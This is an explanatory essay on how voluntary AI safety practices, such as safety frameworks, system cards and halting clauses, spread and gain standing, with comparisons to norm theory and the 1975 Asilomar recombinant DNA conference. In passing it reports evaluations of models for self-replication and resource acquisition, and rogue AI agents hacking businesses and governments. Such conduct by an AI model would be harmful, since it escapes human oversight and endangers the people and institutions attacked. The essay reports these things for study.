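# How voluntary AI safety practices gain standing before the law requires them

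## What counts as a voluntary safety practice, and what standing means

A voluntary AI safety practice is a safety measure an AI developer takes that no law in force requires. Most of the companies concerned are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They publish policies on dangerous capabilities, release test results with new models, disclose accidents and let outside organisations examine their models. They began doing so before legislators asked, and the United States government still relies largely on their willingness to continue. In September 2026 six companies signed a four-point safety plan at the White House, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the outcome as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

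A voluntary safety practice has standing to the degree that others expect companies to follow it and to justify departing from it. Some practices remain the habit of one company, which can skip them without attracting notice. When a company skips a practice that has standing, journalists, officials and competitors ask why.

### Four practices

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards each one triggers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, paired "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". Under one threshold, a model had to have stronger protections if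 it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A system card is a document, released with a model, that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI released one for its o1-preview and o1-mini models in 2024. It rated both models "medium" risk because, as METR notes, they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. The rating came from OpenAI's own safety framework, so readers needed the framework to know what "medium" meant.

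An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety work. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, early access to the model. The center's evaluation team, which later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help.

Incident reporting means telling the public, the authorities or other companies when a system has caused or nearly caused harm. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed a hacking incident involving its AI, the fourth of its kind, according to a report that ran with CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

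### Practices, promises and rules

A practice is something a company does, and a commitment is a public promise to do it, made alone or with others. A company can have either without the other. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists them, including Amazon and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), so their practice preceded the joint promise. Four more companies signed later. At the end of 2025, six of the twenty signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, still had no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing governance, and Samsung had published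 a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and stresses its quality of "oughtness". Regular behaviour is a norm only if departing from it draws disapproval. If every frontier developer bought its chips from the same supplier, nobody would reproach one that switched, so the practice would not be a norm.

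Soft law consists of written standards or pledges that guide conduct but cannot be enforced directly in court. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* uses law professor Gary Marchant's definition, which includes professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and best practices. The Seoul commitments fit this definition, so a document can be both a commitment and soft law. A statute, by contrast, is a law that a legislature enacts and the state can enforce. Codification means writing an existing practice into a statute or binding regulation, as California did with safety frameworks in Senate Bill 53.

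The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (also known as the White House accord), which six companies signed in September 2026, shows how these categories overlap. Signing it was a commitment and the text is soft law, but the companies still have to put it into practice. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They made a weaker promise about their boards, that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same January date. If a signatory misses a deadline and nobody asks for an explanation, the accord will not have produced a norm.

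Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the Joint Commitment as a path towards a self-regulation standard, but thinks it leaves other AI governance questions unanswered. Many industries regulate themselves through a self-regulatory body, an organisation that is run or funded by the industry and writes rules for its own members.

### Why people accept a rule

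A practice's standing shows in how people react when a company drops it. Behind that reaction is legitimacy, a general belief that a rule, or the body behind it, is proper and deserves to be followed. The sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the account that most later researchers cite, distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy by what the belief rests on.

A practice has pragmatic legitimacy when its audience supports it out of self-interest. In November 2026 Canada, France and four other governments joined ten AI companies in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to permit some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* places the pledge in the context of recent attempts by rogue AI agents, some of them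 successful, to hack businesses and governments. A government that could be attacked has reason to favour early warnings, whatever it thinks of the companies' motives.

Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that something is right, and AI safety practices divide opinion on this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, credits the leading laboratories with evaluation protocols, capability thresholds and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) that go beyond any legal requirement. It nevertheless rates the legitimacy of their voluntary commitments as "failing", because no democratic body authorised them and companies revise them unilaterally. An observer can therefore approve of what a rule demands but object to who wrote it, and making the rule stricter does not remove that objection.

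A practice has cognitive legitimacy when people understand it so readily, and take it so much for granted, that they hardly consider an alternative. No AI safety practice has clearly reached this point. The closest is probably the capability threshold, the idea that a model's danger rises in levels with what it can do. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published policies, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for companies to define risk tiers by model capabilities.

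*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, adds conformity with regulation as a further criterion and describes four conditions an organisation can be in: accepted, proper, debated or illegitimate. "Accepted" means that people take the organisation for granted, and "proper" means that someone has examined and approved it. The review's example is an old food company, which its customers simply accept while government inspectors keep checking it. The review treats the state, the media, public opinion and social movements as separate judges, each with its own criteria. A ministry can therefore consider a safety framework proper while the press is still debating it.

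The review also gives reasons for caution about treating legitimacy as evidence of safety. It cites an argument from the 1970s that legitimacy protects an organisation from having its conduct questioned, and it describes "decoupling", in which a compliance programme exists on paper while the real work goes on separately. In AI, a framework that everyone takes for granted may therefore get less scrutiny than one that people still argue about.

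### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle of norms, based on the behaviour of states, mainly in the campaigns for women's suffrage and laws of war.

In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs, who are people or organisations with strong ideas of proper conduct, try to persuade others to adopt them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned to protect the wounded and medical staff. He had to persuade commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. The Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention followed. Norm entrepreneurs also need a platform, which may be a body they found or an existing one with other business. In AI, METR fits the description of a norm entrepreneur because it originated the safety framework, and the international AI summits have served as a platform.

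The second stage begins at a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms rarely tip before about one-third of states have adopted them. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states, roughly a third of the total at the time, to adopt women's suffrage. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. In May 1997, 60 states supported the ban on anti-personnel land mines, and 124 had joined the treaty by December.

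After the tipping point, the norm enters what they call a cascade. States adopt it quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want to be accepted as legitimate, conform with their peers and be well thought of. Supporters encourage adoption with praise, criticism and sometimes material incentives.

In the last stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm and follow it almost automatically, out of habit. Repetition helps, and so does professional training, which teaches new members what their profession values.

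Finnemore and Sikkink caution that no theory explains why norms reach a tipping point or predicts when they will, and many never do. The temperance movement shared many organisers with the suffrage campaign but failed to reach a critical mass. It also matters which states adopt a norm. They call a state "critical" if the norm's goal would suffer without it, as the land-mine ban would have suffered without countries that made mines. A norm can spread without unanimous support, as the ban did although the United States refused to join the treaty.

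Three of sixteen Seoul signatories (19%) had a safety framework in August 2024, and twelve of twenty (60%) had one in December 2025. That is above the one-third figure, but it is limited evidence that safety frameworks have reached a tipping point. The one-third figure describes groups of several dozen to nearly two hundred states, while frontier developers are so few that two or three companies can make up a third. The count also leaves out developers that never signed. And because the signatories had already promised to act, the later frameworks may reflect that promise rather than imitation of rivals. Which companies adopt a practice may be more informative than how many do. Ten companies back the Paris call, but Google and Meta did not sign it, and neither did the governments of the United States and China.

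### Five marks of standing

Expectations can't be observed directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in what people write and say, and keep that evidence separate from whether behaviour changed. The same approach works for standing, which has five observable signs.

1. Rivals copy the practice. The thing to compare is the content, because a title is cheap to copy. All twelve frameworks that METR examined describe safeguards for deployment, but only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

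2. Departures are explained. When the United States defended its continued use of land mines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the defence itself as a sign of the norm, since without one there would have been nothing to justify. Google gave reasons too when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It cited competition and the geopolitical landscape, as the policy writer Peter Wildeford recounts (Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*). An explanation shows that the company felt a need to account for itself. It does not show that the reasons were good.

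3. Officials cite it. A regulator, minister or legislature uses the practice as a benchmark for what companies should do. The European code counts here, as does Senate Bill 53, both of which METR quotes alongside the companies' own policies.

4. Outsiders can check it. They need a text specific enough to compare with conduct, and access to the conduct. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but in September, as CBS News reported, it had still not released the document. Outsiders could not tell whether a company was following it.

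5. Courts or contracts rely on it. A judge may use common practice to decide whether a company took reasonable care, or a customer may make the practice a condition of purchase. The company then owes something to a particular party, who can act if it stops.

Standing is a matter of degree, because a practice may have one mark and lack the rest. The marks also measure only whether people expect a practice. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms of racial superiority once had wide support among people who thought them proper. A safety practice could likewise have all five marks without making any model safer.

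### From pledge to law: a hypothesis

Advocates of voluntary commitments often claim that pledges become best practice and then law. In Wildeford's account, a company writes an internal policy, groups of companies and governments turn similar policies into joint pledges, and the methods that prove workable become industry best practice. If too few companies follow these practices, or the practices fall short, legislators can make them binding and add requirements. His model is aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations before those standards became the basis of federal regulation. The argument has practical appeal because a trial run gives legislators evidence that a rule will work before they impose it.

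Brookings similarly argues that soft law can guide a technology while it develops and then shape hard law once the technology is proven. Its example is Wi-Fi. In April 2020, the US Federal Communications Commission opened 1,200 megahertz of radio spectrum to unlicensed use, partly so that people could benefit from a new version of the industry's standard. But the commission did not require anyone to follow the standard, so the example supports a weaker claim than the one about pledges.

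Wildeford doubts that the aviation pattern will hold for AI. Companies can withdraw a pledge at any time with few immediate consequences, and a company that keeps to its safety measures may fall behind one that does not. Aviation had decades to learn from accidents, while AI capabilities change within two or three years, and some failures could be too severe to allow a second attempt.

The sequence from pledge to law could also stop halfway if governments accept a pledge as a reason not to legislate, and the September 2026 accord can be read that way. The sequence is therefore a hypothesis. Cases support it when a practice had standing before a legislature acted and the statute borrowed its content. The evidence against it includes cases where companies abandoned the practice, lawmakers started from something else, or governments accepted the pledge instead of passing a law.

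## How one developer's practice spreads to others

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of a practice spreading from one frontier developer to its rivals. An outside evaluator developed the idea, one company adopted it, and within about two years eleven more had published their own versions.

### From one proposal to twelve policies

METR, then called ARC Evals, first presented the safety framework as a "responsible scaling policy", where "scaling" means making AI systems more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says a developer should state five things: which dangerous capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections its current models need, how it will test for warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause if protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments.

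In one of METR's worked examples, a model can guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for a biological weapon. The developer would have to keep the model out of use, even internally, unless it was confident that no user, including its own staff, could get that help. If it was not confident that the model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) were safe from theft, it would have to stop developing further models with that capability until its security improved.

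Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published this general account online. METR had already been consulting several parties, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the framework that inspired its own. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay a release whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for a model's level. It also said it hoped that all frontier developers would adopt such policies.

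OpenAI followed with a framework whose first version is dated 18 December 2023 in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. By December 2025, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI also had frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect the following month and requires the largest developers to have one, so any later rise in the number of frameworks is weaker evidence that developers are copying each other.

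Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for this, writing that its policy encouraged other companies and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The timing is consistent with that claim, but Anthropic is judging its own influence, and there were other pressures to adopt such frameworks. The British government, for instance, was also advocating "responsible capability scaling" in 2023. Neither that nor the Seoul promise fully explains why the frameworks resemble one another. The documents are better evidence on that point. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a footnote to its overview listing the sources that informed it, including METR's comparison, Anthropic's policy updates and OpenAI's framework.

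### Which elements became common

METR identifies nine elements in the twelve policies. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. All but Naver's cover the security of model weights. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The rarest element, which METR found in seven, is a commitment to full capability elicitation. This means testing for everything a model can do, for example by first training it not to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that skips this step may conclude that a model is harmless when it simply refused the test requests. The universal elements are also the ones a company can satisfy with general wording, while elicitation and halting conditions can delay a product.

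The range of threats that the policies cover has narrowed in a similar way. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons and eleven cover cyberattacks, but only six cover AI that automates AI research. METR's other worked example in 2023 was "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, which METR itself studied. METR's format spread widely, but by December 2025 only Magic, a company that builds coding models, covered this threat in its policy.

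Some wording has spread among developers' safety policies. In the version METR compared, Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons describes a person with a basic technical background. OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft's to a "medium-skilled actor" with a scientific or technical education. G42's threshold describes someone with only introductory biology experience. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Until October 2024, Anthropic also tested every three months and used a sixfold figure as a safety buffer. The similarity between Naver's and Anthropic's policies may come from copying or from advice both companies received, since METR and a small circle of specialists helped developers write these policies.

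Safety frameworks with similar titles can differ widely, so knowing that a company has one tells a reader little about what it has promised. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and sets no capability thresholds. xAI accepts a model for deployment if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry questions and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

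### Why companies copy one another

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field grow alike because of pressure from bodies they depend on, the shared training and networks of professionals, and imitation under uncertainty. An organisation that does not fully understand its technology, or cannot tell what would count as success, tends to model itself on a peer it regards as successful or legitimate, and may do so without evidence that the peer's arrangement works. DiMaggio and Powell also predicted that a field converges faster when its members can see few alternative models.

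In 2023, METR warned that the science of testing frontier AI for catastrophic risks was "very new" and might not yield reliable warnings. Companies adopted capability thresholds anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Thresholds had therefore spread before anyone had shown that developers could reliably tell when a model crossed one.

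Templates made it easier for developers to copy a safety policy. In 2023, METR published sample language for each component, with guidance on simpler policies for companies that were not at the frontier. METR's *Published company policies* now offers two example drafts and an invitation to ask for help. Companies behind the frontier can also promise to do the expensive work later. Magic's policy, for example, postpones full testing for dangerous capabilities until its models exceed 50% accuracy on a public coding benchmark. G42 borrows test results as well as policy text. If its model scores below an outside model that evaluators have found to be clearly under a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is under it too.

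Publicity gave companies a reason to use the template. Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company's announcement puts pressure on others to match it. METR's index and comparisons add to the pressure because anyone can see which companies are missing from them.

Ideas also spread when people change jobs. METR's 2023 proposal credits Paul Christiano with much of its intellectual content and thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Christiano had earlier led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. DiMaggio and Powell would expect organisations that hire from so small a pool to settle on similar solutions. Practices could have spread through these career moves, but the moves do not prove that any particular clause did.

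There is less evidence that customer pressure spreads safety practices. A bank or hospital that buys an AI service can ask for its safety documents, and a supplier without any has to explain why. But there is little public evidence that these requests led companies to write safety frameworks. The requests matter more for model cards, which buyers and downstream developers use.

### Staged release: a practice that did not spread

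In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It first published a much smaller version, then two larger ones in May and August, and studied how people used each version before releasing the next. It released the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

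Many machine-learning researchers objected. Some thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected a publicity exercise, while others complained that they could not reproduce or check the work. Two graduate students released their own replication of the full model in August, before OpenAI had finished releasing its own. In September Salesforce published CTRL, a model of about the same size, all at once.

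Open publication was already the norm in the field, so OpenAI drew disapproval for withholding GPT-2, while a rival that released everything did not have to justify doing so. OpenAI also gave no general test for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release, so another laboratory that agreed with the caution would still have had to invent its own rule. Four years later, METR proposed a condition that any developer could apply to its own models.

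Commercial changes also reduced the need for staged release. Starting with GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI mostly offered its strongest models through an online service, where it could restrict users or withdraw access without publishing weights. Staged release remains an option in some safety frameworks. Microsoft's framework, for example, lists phased release to trusted users among the measures the company may take for models with novel or advanced capabilities.

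### From model cards to system cards

Also in 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a short standard document. Their paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, set out nine sections for it, including intended uses, training data and ethical considerations. Its main purpose was to show whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people. One of the two example cards gave error rates by age and gender for a system that detects smiles in photographs.

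The model card spread widely, helped by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that gives each model a page for one. A 2024 study of more than 32,000 of these cards, by Weixin Liang and colleagues, found that developers filled in the training section most often and neglected the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with higher downloads. This is some evidence that users reward documentation, but it does not show that they care about the safety sections.

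Frontier developers kept the model card but changed what it covered. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and a longer one for GPT-4 in 2023. Misuse, dangerous capabilities and the company's safeguards took up much of the space that Mitchell and her colleagues had meant for comparisons between groups. Some companies, including Google, still call the newer documents model cards.

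Three releases in 2025 tested how firmly rivals expected a card:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it regarded the first release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the omission in public.

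Google and OpenAI both felt obliged to explain themselves, and xAI's competitors reproached it. People react this way when a practice has standing. But Google and OpenAI relied on their own definitions of "experimental" and "frontier" in their explanations. Senate Bill 53 now removes some of that discretion by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model.

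Anthropic has since added Risk Reports, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires every three to six months. They cover models in public use and certain models that Anthropic uses only internally. A system card appears when a company releases a model, so it can leave out dangers that arise before release.

### Testing the copy: the clause on halting work

A halting clause places no burden on a company until it applies, which makes it a good test of whether companies copied the substance of the safety framework. Early versions gave an explicit answer to METR's question about pausing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current versions of the three oldest frameworks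 differ from that commitment and from one another. OpenAI's current version dates from 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026.

| Framework | Trigger | Effect on development | How rivals come into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A model reaches a "Critical" threshold | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival has released a similar one |
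| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A model reaches a critical capability level for misuse | Development may continue if Google DeepMind judges the security of the weights adequate | Matching the security of comparable models can count as adequate |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A model crosses one of four thresholds | Anthropic follows its own safety plan and explains in a Risk Report whether benefits justify the risks | Anthropic commits to its stricter industry-wide recommendations only where it is confident that rivals follow them |

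Of the three, only OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a direct instruction to stop. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions on deployment. Google DeepMind lists the conditions under which it considers the risk of further development acceptable, but only implies that it would otherwise stop. Its latest version, 3.1, makes the list firmer by dropping the words "for example", which introduced the conditions in version 3.0. But it also specifies that, for misuse, deployment safeguards are necessary only for external release, so internal use and further development can go ahead without them. In its table of thresholds, Anthropic asks a developer to "make a strong argument" that its systems are safe, but does not tell the developer to halt if the argument fails. Anthropic says it changed its policy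 because of the danger that it would stop while less careful rivals carried on.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted a provision about rivals, which METR had included in 2023 with strict conditions. In METR's version, a developer could continue scaling if competitors' scaling created unacceptable risks, but only after exhausting other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's version is the closest to METR's. If the company justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company. OpenAI's provision, reported by Fortune (2025), came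 with a promise to publicly acknowledge any adjustment made under it. Google DeepMind treats the comparison as one consideration in an ordinary risk judgement.

A company's practice can be stricter than its written policy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Most of OpenAI's safety framework dated from 2023, when such a model was hypothetical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, the company had paused some internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic added a sentence to its policy in April 2026 to clarify that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require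 it.

Safety cases, a newer practice, may be replacing the halting clause. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has introduced them, Google DeepMind calls for one when a model reaches a critical capability level, and the "strong argument" in Anthropic's recommendations serves much the same purpose. The three companies are converging on a written justification for going ahead, which each initially judges for itself.

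## How scientists and employees lend a practice authority

A company has an interest in the outcome when it judges its own safety case. Scientists and employees can give a practice authority that the company cannot, because they understand the technology and sometimes lose something by speaking out. The best-documented example comes from biology. In 1974 a group of researchers asked their own field to stop certain experiments, and within two years the rules that grew from their request were a condition of public funding.

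### The pause on recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the laboratory of Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the resulting molecules into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first but postponed the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

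The worry returned in 1973, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy and use genes that scientists had spliced into them. Researchers at a conference that summer appealed to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published an open letter in *Science* asking colleagues to defer two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the hazards: giving bacteria a resistance gene of a type their species did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

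Many scientists protested the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that everyone observed it. Its demands were modest, and it lasted only seven months. Any researcher could tell whether a planned experiment fell under it. Cohen and Boyer, who had as much to gain as anyone from continuing, had signed the letter calling for it.

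In February 1975, about 150 scientists, several lawyers and sixteen journalists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide how researchers could resume the work that the letter had told them to put off. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching containment to the estimated risk and described four levels. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving, and used bacteria and plasmids that tests had shown could not spread outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. The organisers urged individual scientists to use the proposals as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes.

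The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of this research, had already set up an advisory committee, and in June 1976 it issued detailed guidelines. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK2, for example, required bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored the guidelines.

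That penalty worked partly because it came from a familiar source. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) a field that depended on public money distributed by panels of fellow scientists. Researchers who already accepted those panels' decisions on their grants had less reason to resent a similar panel's decisions on their safety measures. Guidelines were also easier to revise than a statute. In 1979 the NIH relaxed the requirements for work with *E. coli*, after such experiments had caused no harm. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, and none became law.

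Even laboratories that the NIH funded did not always follow its rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues learned of the breach in February but kept working with the clones, which they later destroyed. The episode came to light through rumours, a university inquiry and a reporter's questions. According to Yi, an observer in Boyer's laboratory around this time wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

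### What the Asilomar model left out

The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but did not. Signer wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group he belonged to, wrote to the participants that such decisions needed public participation. At the opening session, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded human genetic engineering and military uses of the technology from the discussion.

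Berg has replied to this criticism that those possibilities were remote in 1975, while scientists were already planning the risky experiments. The narrow agenda probably helped the meeting reach agreement in under four days. It also meant that the participants' authority did not extend much beyond laboratory safety, the question they had settled.

Stanford also had a commercial interest in the research, and applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, between the letter and the conference. Berg knew of the application and feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most participants had not heard of it. At the NIH's 1976 hearing on its draft guidelines, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that people might suspect the scientists writing them had a stake in the outcome. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the NIH itself had a conflict of interest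 because it both funded and regulated the research. The agency added lay members to its committee in 1978. Fredrickson had doubted that they could follow the science, but came to think that they eased the political tension.

The largest gap was industry. Scheffler (2025) writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the NIH guidelines did not bind biotechnology companies because they took no federal grants. According to the National Library of Medicine, however, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories of the time to comply. Scheffler's account fits the later record better, since the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky was still warning Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1980 that no federal rule restrained commercial users.

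The NIH guidelines did influence one company, though not in the way intended. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make human insulin and other hormones in bacteria. The guidelines were written for natural DNA, which might carry unknown viral genes, so Genentech used synthetic genes and avoided the heaviest requirements. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists who made the genes, later said that the controversy had influenced the switch to synthetic DNA.

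Local governments closed part of the gap. Cambridge appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders, and in 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that required "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines and banned P4 work altogether. Biogen, the first biotechnology company to move there, helped the city adapt the ordinance to industrial production in 1981, and agreed to inspections and to pay the cost of complying. Its managers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and they preferred a city that had already settled its dispute over the technology to neighbouring ones where the outcome was uncertain. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had such rules. A city council had thus made the scientists' proposals law for companies, although the Asilomar organisers had never consulted the city's voters.

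### Scientists' statements on AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar. It published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. The signatories said that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that AI systems able to improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict controls.

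The Asilomar AI principles gave laboratories no specific steps to follow and left each developer to decide what "strict" meant. Participants in the 1975 Asilomar conference, by contrast, had described which cabinet, gloves and bacterial strain an experiment needed. California's legislature endorsed the AI principles in 2018 in a resolution without legal force. It is hard to identify a decision that a developer made differently because of the principles.

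Two statements in 2023 came closer to the Berg letter, each in a different respect. In March the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed this specific, time-limited request, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but few of them controlled a large training run, and no leading developer announced a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included people who did control large training runs, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for no particular action, so none of them had to change anything.

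The May statement affected what politicians felt able to say. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. The British government convened the first international AI safety summit in November, although the release of GPT-4 and the companies' own lobbying also encouraged this kind of action.

In March 2024, more than ninety scientists who use AI to design proteins, including the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, published a set of commitments. They promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening at this stage makes sense because a designed protein exists only as data until someone makes the DNA that encodes it. Like the Berg letter, the promise covered something its signatories could do themselves.

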